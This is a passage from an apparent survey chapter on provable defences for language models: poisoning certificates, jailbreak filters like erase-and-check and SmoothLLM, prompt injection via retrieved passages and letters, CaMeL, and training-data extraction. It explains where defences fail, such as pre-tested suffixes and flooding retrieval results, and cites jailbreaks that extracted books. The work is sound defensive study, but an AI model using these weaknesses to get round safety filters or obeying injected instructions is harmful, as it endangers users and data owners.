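Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the average damage from such attacks. At each step, the attacker supplies the next example with a fixed probability and may choose it after seeing everything that has happened so far. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the parameters are θ, let θ′ be the parameters after the next update, and let λ be any function of the parameters. The long-run average damage is at most the largest value of

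ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

over all parameters and permitted hostile examples. Over many steps, the changes in λ largely cancel, so only the average damage remains.

Suppose the bank keeps a running score θ and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings are all 0, but each rating has a 5% chance of coming from the attacker, who can pick any value between −1 and 1. Let the damage be |θ| and let λ = 10|θ|. Each update shrinks |θ| by a tenth, and a hostile rating then adds at most 0.1. The expected change in λ is therefore at most −|θ| + 0.05, and adding the damage |θ| gives at most 0.05. The long-run average damage cannot exceed 0.05 under any strategy, and an attacker who always submits 1 reaches this bound.

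Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned, and none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certified bounds. They also applied the method to HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings for language-model replies. The pretrained model BERT converted each prompt and reply into features, and a linear reward model learned to predict the ratings from them. The certificates limit the reward model's average error on helpfulness and correctness. They do not cover a language model trained on that reward, which may learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates.

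## Can a language model be proved to resist hostile prompts and documents?

People who write to the bank's model could still manipulate it even if its training data were clean. A certificate that covers only small changes, like those used for images, would not protect the bank either, because an attacker who wants help with fraud can add as much text as the model will read. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that the hostile addition can be longer than the request. Certificates for prompts therefore need a different limit, such as one on the number of added tokens, the number of hostile documents or the actions the model can take.

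### Erasing what the attacker added

Suppose the bank's chat assistant has a filter, a model that checks whether each prompt asks for something harmful. The filter blocks a plain request for help forging a payslip, but lets the same request through when the attacker adds a certain string of odd tokens to the end. An automated search can find such a string.

Kumar and colleagues' defence, erase-and-check, works as follows:

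1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat this until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter objects to any of these versions.

If the attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions tested is the original request. If the filter blocks the original request, erase-and-check must therefore block the attacked prompt too. This guarantee holds whatever tokens the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows everything about the filter.

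The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. For a prompt that arrives with 100 tokens, of which up to 20 are hostile, it is:

| Position of the hostile tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered | More than 10²⁰ |

Even three scattered tokens would require 166,751 checks. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens and included this case to show that the proof extends to it.

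Calculating certified accuracy requires no attacks, because it equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. On AdvBench, a collection of such requests, it was 92% when the language model Llama 2 served as the filter and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. These figures hold for additions of any length up to d. For comparison, an earlier attack that added 20 tokens had reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as little as 16%.

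Each extra version checked makes the filter more likely to reject a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT filter 98%.

Erase-and-check has a real certificate, since the threat set is explicit and the proof makes no assumption about how the attack works. But the guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy. If the filter misses 8% of plain requests, an attacker can send one of those without adding anything. The 100% result may also not hold for requests from elsewhere, because DistilBERT was trained on other AdvBench requests. The certificate covers only tokens added to a plain request, so it does not apply when an attacker rewords the request or hides it in a story.

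The proof also covers only harmful prompts mistaken for harmless ones, not the reverse. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want to make their own harmless prompt look harmful. This is less convincing for documents that several people handle, because someone who could add a harmful sentence to another customer's letter could get the whole letter blocked.

The bank may not need to check every version if it can do without a proof. Kumar and colleagues also ran the filter on a random 30% of the versions and detected over 90% of attacked prompts. Such a sample will often miss the exact original request, but the filter can also flag versions with a few leftover attack tokens.

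### Assuming that attacks are fragile

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that hostile suffixes found by GCG, an automated search method, tend to stop working when they contain a few typing errors. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A separate check decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one of the other answers. The method resembles randomised smoothing, but its proof is quite different.

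The smoothing theorem is based on the votes for the actual input and holds even for the most damaging classifier consistent with them. SmoothLLM's theorem instead assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it works if fewer than k characters of the suffix are changed and always fails if k or more are. The attack's chance of success can then be calculated. For example, if the last 100 characters of a 240-character prompt are the attacker's suffix, and each copy has 24 characters altered at random, an average of ten of these fall in the suffix, and at least six do in 97.8% of copies. If k is 6, the attack fails in each of those copies. With ten copies, the chance that it works in more than half is about two in 100 million.

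That tiny number depends entirely on the assumption, and the bank can't check whether the next hostile prompt satisfies it. An ordinary certificate covers every attack within a stated size, whereas this one covers every attack that the defence's random changes would break, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and support it with their measurements of existing attacks.

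*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption with attacks generated from 500 harmful requests against the seven-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters were changed, but it did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. The fitted curve for GCG suffixes with randomly replaced characters on Llama 2 levelled off at 1.3%. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, withstood the changes better, as one would expect, since its prompts are ordinary sentences and the changes are like a few typing errors.

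They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack is (k, ε)-unstable, meaning it succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. Their worked example uses the prompt above with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, values taken from the fitted curve. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 97.8%, or about 92.9%. By their formula, an attack on ten copies succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts, far less often than the one in 20 allowed by the example's target of 95% protection.

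However, the formula requires a value of ε that holds for every suffix, and the curve gives only an average over many. Suppose 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% always survive. The average survival rate is still 5%, but voting doesn't stop the suffixes that survive, however many copies the bank uses. The attack then succeeds about 5% of the time, about 2,500 times as often as the formula allows. An attacker could also test suffixes against random changes in advance and send only those that survive.

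Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the altered copies, and they recommend measuring ε again for each model and type of attack. Their result is best read as a prediction about attacks like those measured. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined tests with the same weakness and found that defences that had stopped known attacks failed against new ones.

### Hiding most of the prompt

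Random ablation avoids assumptions about the attack. It leaves the bank's own instructions intact and makes copies of the customer's message, each showing a random k of the N tokens and hiding the rest. The model decides whether to refuse each copy, and the majority decision is used. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this method to prompts in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They hide tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, and fine-tune the model on incomplete prompts so that it can still recognise harmful ones.

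If the attacker replaces r tokens, a random copy contains none of them with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. Copies that contain none of the replaced tokens look exactly as they did before the attack, so their votes stay the same. As with bagging, all the others may switch sides in the worst case, so refusal is certain to win if its original lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

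Suppose a harmful message has 100 tokens, each copy keeps only ten of them, and the model refuses every copy. If the attacker replaces one token, 90% of copies don't contain the replacement, so the model still refuses them. With six replacements, 52% of copies are unaffected, which still guarantees a majority for refusal, but with seven only 47% are unaffected and the certificate no longer holds.

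The published theorem contains a serious error. The proof by Cheng and colleagues gives a required lead of 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the algorithm state it as 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. For example, suppose a model refuses any text that lacks the word "please", and each copy keeps 70 of the message's 100 tokens. If the original message lacks the word, the model refuses every copy and the lead is 1. For one replaced token, ρ is 0.3 and the published condition requires a lead of only 0.4, so the algorithm certifies the message. But if an attacker replaces one token with "please", about 70% of copies contain the word, and the vote changes despite the certificate.

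With the correct condition, no lead is large enough unless ρ is above one half. A certificate for even one replaced token therefore requires each copy to hide more than half of the message. The table gives the reported results for Llama-3-8B, with the largest radius that the proof supports in the last column:

| Defence | GCG success rate | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Reported average radius (tokens) | Largest provable radius |
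|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 96.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, 70% of tokens kept | 1.2% | 94.1% | 14.6 | 0 |
| Ablation, 50% kept | 0.5% | 86.5% | 18.4 | 0 |
| Ablation, 30% kept | 0.1% | 68.2% | 22.5 | 1 |

The reported radii are larger than even the published condition allows. With 70% of tokens kept and all 100,000 copies in agreement, that condition would allow at most seven replacements, regardless of the message's length.

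The low attack success rates are measurements that do not depend on the theorem. They suggest that hiding tokens and fine-tuning the model both help against known attacks, but they are not certificates. In the same tests, GCG succeeded 12.4% of the time against erase-and-check and 3.5% against SmoothLLM. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 88.5% with erase-and-check and 74.3% with SmoothLLM. Cheng and colleagues list erase-and-check as a heuristic and SmoothLLM as the leading certified defence, although only erase-and-check has a proof that holds without assumptions about the attack.

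The figures for harmless tasks are also hard to trust. Cheng and colleagues say they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but for ablation with 70% of tokens kept, they report 94.1% in one place and 67.9% in another. In the second set of results, keeping only 10% of tokens lowered accuracy to 34.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The bank could avoid much of this loss by using the vote only to decide whether to refuse, and then letting the model answer the full message.

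A sound version of random ablation could certify that a model resists the replacement of a few tokens. It would not cover a long suffix, because the proof requires all the other tokens to stay in place, and a suffix adds tokens instead of replacing them.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) weakens the same bound in a different way. It replaces random words with synonyms and multiplies the largest possible shift in votes, 1 − ρ, by a "semantic recovery stability" factor γ between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives a larger certified radius, but a model that reacts to a single word, like the one above, can produce the full shift, so only γ = 1 is safe without further knowledge of the model. CluCERT also first uses a language model to reduce the text to its most important words, and calculates the radius for this shortened text. If changing one word of the original alters which words are selected,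 the shortened text may change in several places, and a radius of one word no longer covers the attack.

### From one message to a conversation

An attacker in a chat gets many attempts and can use early replies to prepare later attempts. If the model stays safe with probability at least p in each turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. Even with p = 0.95, this lower bound falls to about 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

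In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow this decline. They convert each conversation so far into a list of numbers and sort these lists into clusters, which they call modes. The worst case within a mode may be much better than the worst case overall, so they bound each mode separately and treat moves between modes as a separate risk. In their example, three of 20 turns are moves between modes. If each turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98 and each move with probability 0.7, the lower bound on the probability that the whole conversation is safe is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. A single worst case of 0.9 for every turn would give only 12%.

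Another bound uses the distance between the current conversation and the nearest unsafe one. If each turn has a probability of at least β of keeping the conversation safe and preserving at least a fixed fraction of this distance, the conversation stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ. With β = 0.98, the bank could allow five turns before the bound fell below 90%.

Liu and colleagues combined the two ideas and compared the bounds with the safety they measured under attack:

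| Model | Turns | Bound | Measured safety, gradual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 36% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 2% | 22% |

The rule for multiplying the probabilities is a theorem, but the probabilities themselves are not certified. Each should be the lowest probability of safety across every conversation in a mode and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 random samples per mode. If one permitted message in 10,000 breaks the model, there is a 99% chance that 100 random samples include no such message, but an attacker who searches for one may well find it.

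The threat set is also very small. It permits five character edits to a reference message in each turn, whereas real multi-turn attacks lead the model step by step from a harmless subject to a harmful one. Liu and colleagues tested a gradual attack based on one called Crescendo, and measured safety stayed above the bounds. But their version followed fixed templates, while the original adapts to the model's replies. They cite near-perfect success rates for the original against commercial models in fewer than ten turns, which would put actual safety close to zero, well below the 32% for GPT-4o at ten turns. The theorem would still hold, because Crescendo's messages lie outside its threat set, but the bank could not use the 32% to decide how long a chat may safely last.

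The framework would be more useful with a true worst-case bound for each turn, because it could then show how quickly even a good guarantee for single messages weakens over a conversation.

### One hostile passage among ten

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. When the model processes all the passages together, one hostile passage can override the others, for instance with a statement that they are out of date.

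*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages. A fixed procedure then combines the answers. A hostile passage may completely control the answer based on it or its group, but it has no effect on the other answers.

Suppose an employee of the bank asks what the charge is for repaying a certain loan early, and the search returns ten passages. The charge is 2% in eight genuine passages, 1% in an old leaflet and zero in a passage from an attacker. The separate answers give 2% eight votes and the other two figures one each, so 2% wins.

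The lead of seven votes also gives a certificate, calculated in the same way as for poisoned shards. After three replacements, 2% would still win by five votes to four, but after four it would lose by four to five. Any list that differs from this one in at most three passages therefore gives the same answer, and the bank does not need to know which passage is hostile.

Free text makes the vote harder because one model may write "2%" and another "two per cent of the balance". One way round this is to count keywords, keep those that appear in enough answers (for example, at least three), and have a model write the final reply from them. The word "free" from the hostile passage would not reach three answers, but a single hostile passage could lift other keywords from two answers to three, or push some from three to two. A proof must cover the final reply for every combination of keywords the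 attacker could cause, and four borderline keywords give up to 16 combinations.

Some questions can't be answered when the model reads each passage separately. If a customer's loan type is in one passage and the charge for that type is in another, no single passage contains the answer. Reading passages in pairs helps only if the right two are paired. It also leaves five votes instead of ten, so even a unanimous vote withstands only two hostile passages instead of four.

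More importantly, the certificate limits the number of hostile passages that the search returns but does not cover how they got there. If the search scores each document separately, adding one hostile document to the collection displaces at most one of the ten passages. But an attacker who writes ten documents that closely match the question may fill the whole list, and ten is a tiny share of a large collection. The collections used to test *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method for combining retrieved texts, contain 2.7 to 8.8 million texts.

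By default, those tests retrieve eight texts and make 20% of them hostile, which rounds down to one. PRA-RAG draws several sets of three texts from the eight and combines what the sets contain. Of the 56 possible sets, 35 exclude the hostile text. With two hostile texts, only 20 sets would exclude both. A rule that needs most sets to be free of hostile texts would therefore work in the default test but could fail with one more hostile text.

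### Fixing the plan before reading

Voting works only if most of the passages are benign. For a system that can send emails or move money, the bank can limit what documents can make the system do, which gives a guarantee that holds even if every document is hostile.

CaMeL is a design of this kind. Suppose a clerk asks the system to send customer 4471 the statement requested in the customer's latest letter. A planning model reads only the clerk's request, which the bank trusts, and writes a short program:

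1. Fetch the latest letter from customer 4471.
2. Find the month that the letter asks for.
3. Fetch the statement for that month.
4. Email it to the address that the bank has on file.

Ordinary software then runs the program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the letter in step 2 and returns a month. If the letter contains an instruction to transfer money, that instruction may completely control the second model's output, but the model can still only return a wrong value. If it returns "transfer £5,000" as the month, the software will try to look up a statement for that month, and the program will fail.

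The argument is a simple case of information-flow control. The program depends only on the clerk's request, so it is the same whatever the letter says. It contains no transfer, so no letter can cause one. The letter can't change the recipient either, because the address comes from the bank's records. It can still determine the month and, if the program has branches, may determine which one runs.

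Some requests let the document determine more of what the system does. If the clerk asks the system to reply to the email address in the letter, the attacker can supply that address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against the bank's rules before every tool call. A rule might allow account data to go only to addresses in the bank's own records. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts the tools that a system may use. A sandbox that allows email cannot stop a hostile document from making the system send private data in a plausible message.

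These guarantees hold only if the bank's rules are right and the software enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python because some of its features, such as errors that stop a program, make it hard to prove where information can flow. Suppose a program looks up a customer's balance, stops with an error if it is negative, and otherwise sends a third party an email that doesn't mention the balance. If no email arrives, the third party learns that the customer is overdrawn, although no rule about the content of emails has been broken. The paper points to languages such as FlowCaml, which can reject programs with forbidden information flows before they run.

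The guarantee also does not cover the planning model. This model may write a harmful program if it misinterprets the clerk's request, or if the wording happens to trigger a backdoor that the model's supplier planted. Only the rules on tool calls could then block the program's actions. CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks, because in those the attacker is the person making the request.

These guarantees limit the tasks that the system can do. It can plan how to send a statement before reading the letter, but if a clerk says "do whatever this customer asks", the plan depends on what the letter says. The bank could let the letter select from a menu of permitted responses, but an attacker could then choose any action on the menu. It could instead ask the clerk to approve each step, but clerks who approve dozens of steps a day may stop reading them. How useful the system remains therefore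 depends on how much of the bank's work follows a pattern that the bank can write down in advance.

A fixed plan also does not protect against false information in documents. If the clerk asks for a summary of a letter that misstates a loan charge, the summary may repeat the false figure, and the clerk may act on it. RobustRAG can correct a false figure when most of the retrieved passages are right. If the attacker wrote all ten passages, its vote produces the false figure, but CaMeL can still prevent a transfer that the clerk never requested.

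## What must a guarantee against training-data extraction rule out?

A system that no letter can trick into moving money may still reveal what its training letters said. To certify that it won't, the bank must first decide which leaks to rule out, because an attacker might learn anything from a single yes or no to a whole letter. The main possibilities, roughly in order of how much the attacker learns, are:

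| Event | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete letter | Whether the bank trained on it |
| Attribute inference | A letter with one detail missing | The missing detail, such as an income |
| Extraction with a known prefix | The opening of a letter | The exact words that follow |
| Approximate reconstruction | Anything up to all the other letters | A close version of a whole letter |
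| Extraction without a prefix | Access to the model | Exact text of which the attacker had no part |

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that an attacker who tests membership needs a candidate record, while one who extracts text usually needs a long enough prefix and a way to check that the output is genuine.

### Which bounds carry over

An exact copy is also a close copy, so a guarantee against close copies covers exact ones, but a guarantee against only exact copies doesn't cover other close copies. Similarly, a guarantee that holds for every prompt covers prompts that contain a letter's opening, but a guarantee for only those prompts doesn't cover the rest.

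*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) summarises how Salem and colleagues linked several of the other attacks in a chain. Differential privacy limits reconstruction, and a limit on reconstruction in turn limits membership and attribute inference. The last step holds even though reconstruction reveals more than membership, because the attacker in this version of reconstruction knows all the other records and may also know that the missing record is one of two candidates. In that case, reconstructing the record only means choosing between the two.

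Verbatim extraction does not fit into this chain, because a model can resist membership inference and still allow extraction. Someone who extracts a unique letter does learn that the bank trained on it, but membership inference depends on how much a letter raises the probability of an output, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. Suppose a model prints the bank's standard complaints wording 30% of the time if it trained without a certain letter, and 31% if it trained with it. The wording is easy to extract, but seeing it reveals almost nothing about whether the model trained on that letter. Now suppose that a letter raises the probability of a unique sentence from one in a trillion to one in a million. An attacker who has the sentence and can see the model's probabilities may recognise the increase, but one who doesn't have the sentence would need about a million attempts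 to extract it.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found a similar gap in practice. Even the easiest to extract of the training texts it examined would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that either of the two risks can occur without the other. In one construction, the model narrows each step of a secret to a few equally likely options. If it narrowed each digit of a 16-digit card number to two, an auditor who knew the number would see the probability of every correct digit rise from 10% to 50%, but an attacker would still face 65,536 equally likely numbers. In the opposite construction, the model prints the secret after a reserved trigger and otherwise behaves as if the secret had not been in its training data. Common audits miss the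 secret because they check how well the model predicts it from its opening characters. Che and colleagues reproduced this failure on models with billions of parameters, although causing it requires control of the training run.

Differential privacy bounds an attacker's chance of extracting a text only relative to their chance of guessing it without the model. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds of the same form for the three risks in its title.

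### Measuring how easily text comes out

The usual test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a training text and generates the next 50, always choosing the most probable token. The text counts as extracted if the generated tokens exactly match the original.

This test can miss text that users would see, because deployed models usually choose tokens partly at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct token was the model's first choice 36 times in a row and then its second choice once. The standard test's output diverged from the training text at that point, but with random sampling the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

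Hayes and colleagues therefore count a text as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it at least once with probability p or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this means

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p.

With q = 0.162, four attempts give at least an even chance of success, and 14 give at least a 90% chance. The tester can find q without sampling by running the model once over the known text and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Even if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, q is only about 0.005, so a high q for a long, distinctive passage is strong evidence of memorisation.

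Hayes and colleagues applied both measures to 10,000 emails from the Enron dataset, which was in the training data of the Pythia models. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the standard test extracted 1.3% of the emails, while unlimited attempts would extract 9.04%. Chance explains little of this extraction, because with 500,000 attempts and p = 0.9, the rate was 4.4% for the training emails and 0.3% for emails from another collection.

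Canary exposure measures memorisation of a random string that the developer planted in the training data. The tester ranks the canary among all possible strings of the same form, from most to least probable under the model, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary).

If the bank plants a random six-digit code, the code has a million possible values. A code that ranks first has an exposure of about 19.9, while one that ranks in the middle, as a typical unseen code would, has an exposure of 1. The model may still be unlikely to print a code with high exposure, since even the most probable of a million codes can be improbable. Real letters may also be easier to memorise than random digits, so low exposure for the code does not show that the model hasn't memorised the letters.

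### Books and patients' names

Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021, and a team led by Milad Nasr extracted it from ChatGPT in 2023. More recent experiments have recovered much longer passages.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They took a 50-token prefix every ten characters through each book and calculated q for the next 50 tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a q of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. The model could also write out nearly all of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. Most models had not memorised most of the books. As a check, they tested Llama on books published after its training, and no passage reached their threshold of 0.1%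 apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

Production models have safeguards that these open-weight models lack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to recover books from four production models in August and September 2025. The highest shares recovered of the same Harry Potter book were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long, nearly exact passages. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

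Famous books appear in many places online, so they are a poor guide to private letters. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the bank's in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from about 26,000 German hospital reports. Names of patients and other people appeared in the reports but not in the plans the models learned to write. To test each model, they gave it the 50 tokens before a name and, in a stronger version, also the name's first letter.

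Given the first letter, Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but both totals contained only 15 different names. For Llama 3.1 8B the number fell from 83 to 48. Counting any name from anywhere in the reports gave the smaller model 9,638 matches before it had trained on them, presumably because many names are common, and 11,754 afterwards. Fine-tuning made some names easier to extract, but a raw count of matches greatly overstates what the model learned from the reports.

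### Why common safeguards are not certificates

Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data, which helps because models tend to memorise repeated text more. But it doesn't bound the risk of extracting a letter that appears only once, and repetition isn't the only cause of memorisation. In the hospital experiment, a name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

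An output filter compares what the model writes with a list of protected texts. If it checks every reply, the bank can prove that no listed passage will leave the system word for word. But a copy with one word changed may reveal just as much, and Ippolito and colleagues warned in 2023 that filters for exact copies miss such near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An older Llama model continued a passage exactly 14.3% of the time, and another 21.5% of the time it produced two close variants that an exact-match filter would let through. For some other texts, the probability of an exact copy was zero while that of a near copy exceeded 85%. Across Wikipedia passages, including near copies raised the share that counted as extractable from OLMo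 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for protected text, but the text may remain in the weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that GPT-4o initially reproduced no run of more than 26 words from 81 books. After further training on other books, it and two other models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of over 460 words. The percentages include matches as short as five words, and when the training and test books were by different authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. The long runs are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages that refusal training had hidden the text without removing it.

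Newer methods can have the same weakness. In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) insert a layer that compresses the model's internal values just before it chooses each token. The layer substantially reduced extraction in their tests on four books, but there is no proof that it always will. The original weights also stay unchanged, so anyone with the model file can remove the layer.

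### Does accuracy require memorisation?

A guarantee that prevents a model from memorising anything might also make it less accurate. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2020) considers data that fall into many kinds, a large share of them rare. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each kind is, and the other kinds don't help it label a rare one.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 letters, and 2,000 of them are each the only example of their kind. Any one of these kinds might never recur, but in a long-tailed distribution each may account for about one in 10,000 future letters. Together they would make up about 20% of future letters, and a model that had not learned from the 2,000 examples could only guess their labels. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorise all 2,000 labels, including those for kinds that never recur.

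This argument concerns labels rather than whole texts. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) go further in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They construct tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must retain a large share of all the information in its training data, most of it irrelevant. A learning algorithm with only one example of a kind cannot distinguish the details that define the kind from accidental ones, so it has to keep nearly all of them.

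It is unclear whether these assumptions hold for the bank. A pretrained model may already have learned many rare kinds of letter from public text, and would then need to learn less from any single customer's letter. Where the assumptions do hold, any guarantee that strictly limits the influence of each letter, as private training does, must reduce accuracy on rare cases. But the theorems only concern what a model retains, so they don't rule out a model that uses a rare letter to sort similar ones without ever revealing its text.

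### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the bank tests 3,000 randomly chosen letters from its collection of a million and extracts none. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of its letters are extractable by that test, but that could still be nearly 1,000 letters. An average can also hide extreme cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in the collection from which Cooper and colleagues drew their 200 books, yet it had memorised almost all of *1984*.

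Even a letter that passes the test may not be safe, because a different prompt might extract it. In the experiments on books, longer prefixes exposed additional passages. Near copies are even harder to rule out. A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced, so nobody can add up all their probabilities. The bank could sample outputs instead, but if the variants have a combined probability of 1%, it would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The search method in the 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues takes much less computation and gives a proven lower limit on the risk. A lower limit can show that a text is extractable, but a certificate needs an upper limit.

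Liu, Evans and Xiong propose a definition that a certificate against extraction could use. A system is (l, b)-inextractable if any attacker who can only query it needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it print any run of l tokens from the protected text. With b = 20, that is about a million queries. The definition covers every protected passage and every prompt, but it does not cover attackers who have the weights.

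## How does differential privacy bound extraction?

Differential privacy can set an upper limit on extraction, which tests cannot do, but the bank has to build it into training. Developers usually do this with DP-SGD, the private form of gradient descent also used in the backdoor certificates. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) set out the version of DP-SGD that most later work uses.

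### One private training step

Each letter has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change every weight so that the model fits that letter better. A step of DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Form a batch by including each letter with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Calculate each letter's gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
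4. Update the weights with the result and record what the step cost in privacy.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Adding or removing one letter can therefore move the total by at most 1, whatever the letter contains.

Hiding a letter's contribution takes both clipping and noise. Without clipping, a very unusual letter might have a gradient of length 5,000, which noise with a standard deviation of 1 could not hide. Without noise, an attacker who saw the total and knew all the other letters could calculate their clipped gradients, subtract them, and be left with the gradient of the unknown letter.

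*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proves that an attacker can recover a training record exactly from linear or logistic regression trained without noise, even when the record is mixed with many others. The attacker needs the final weights and every other training record, and finds the missing one by solving a system of equations.

The model can still learn from the noisy totals because common patterns add up. If 5,000 letters in a batch push the weights in the same direction, they can move the total by up to 5,000, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only σ. An account number that appears in a single letter can move the total by at most 1.

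### Adding up the cost

The usual analysis assumes that the attacker sees the noisy total from every step. The final weights depend on the letters only through these totals, so the guarantee also covers the weights and every reply the model gives. Unlike inextractability, the guarantee therefore holds even against someone who has copied the model file.

Random batches lower the ε of each step, because most steps do not use a given letter. If a step has an ε of 1 for the letters in its batch and q is 1%, its ε for the whole collection is about 0.017. Over 1,000 steps, these values would add up to 17.

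That sum is too pessimistic. The noise makes some steps look as if the letter was present and others as if it was absent, so the evidence partly cancels. If we ignore each step's small δ, the strong composition theorem lowers the total ε to about 3.1, in return for a δ of one in a million.

Abadi and colleagues reduced the figure further with the moments accountant, which uses the exact shape of the Gaussian noise. For T steps, it gives roughly

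ε ≈ q√(T log(1/δ)) / σ.

Doubling the noise halves ε, and training for four times as many steps doubles it. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) gives the improvement over strong composition as a factor of order √log(1/δ) in ε and Tq in δ. In practice, developers calculate ε with software that gives tighter values than this formula. Newer accountants track the whole privacy profile described earlier instead of a single (ε, δ) pair.

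Better accounting lowers the ε that the bank can prove, without changing the model. It may not lower ε much further for an attacker who sees every training step, because the attacks in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) showed that the calculated guarantee can then be almost exactly as strong as the true one.

### From ε to a chance of extraction

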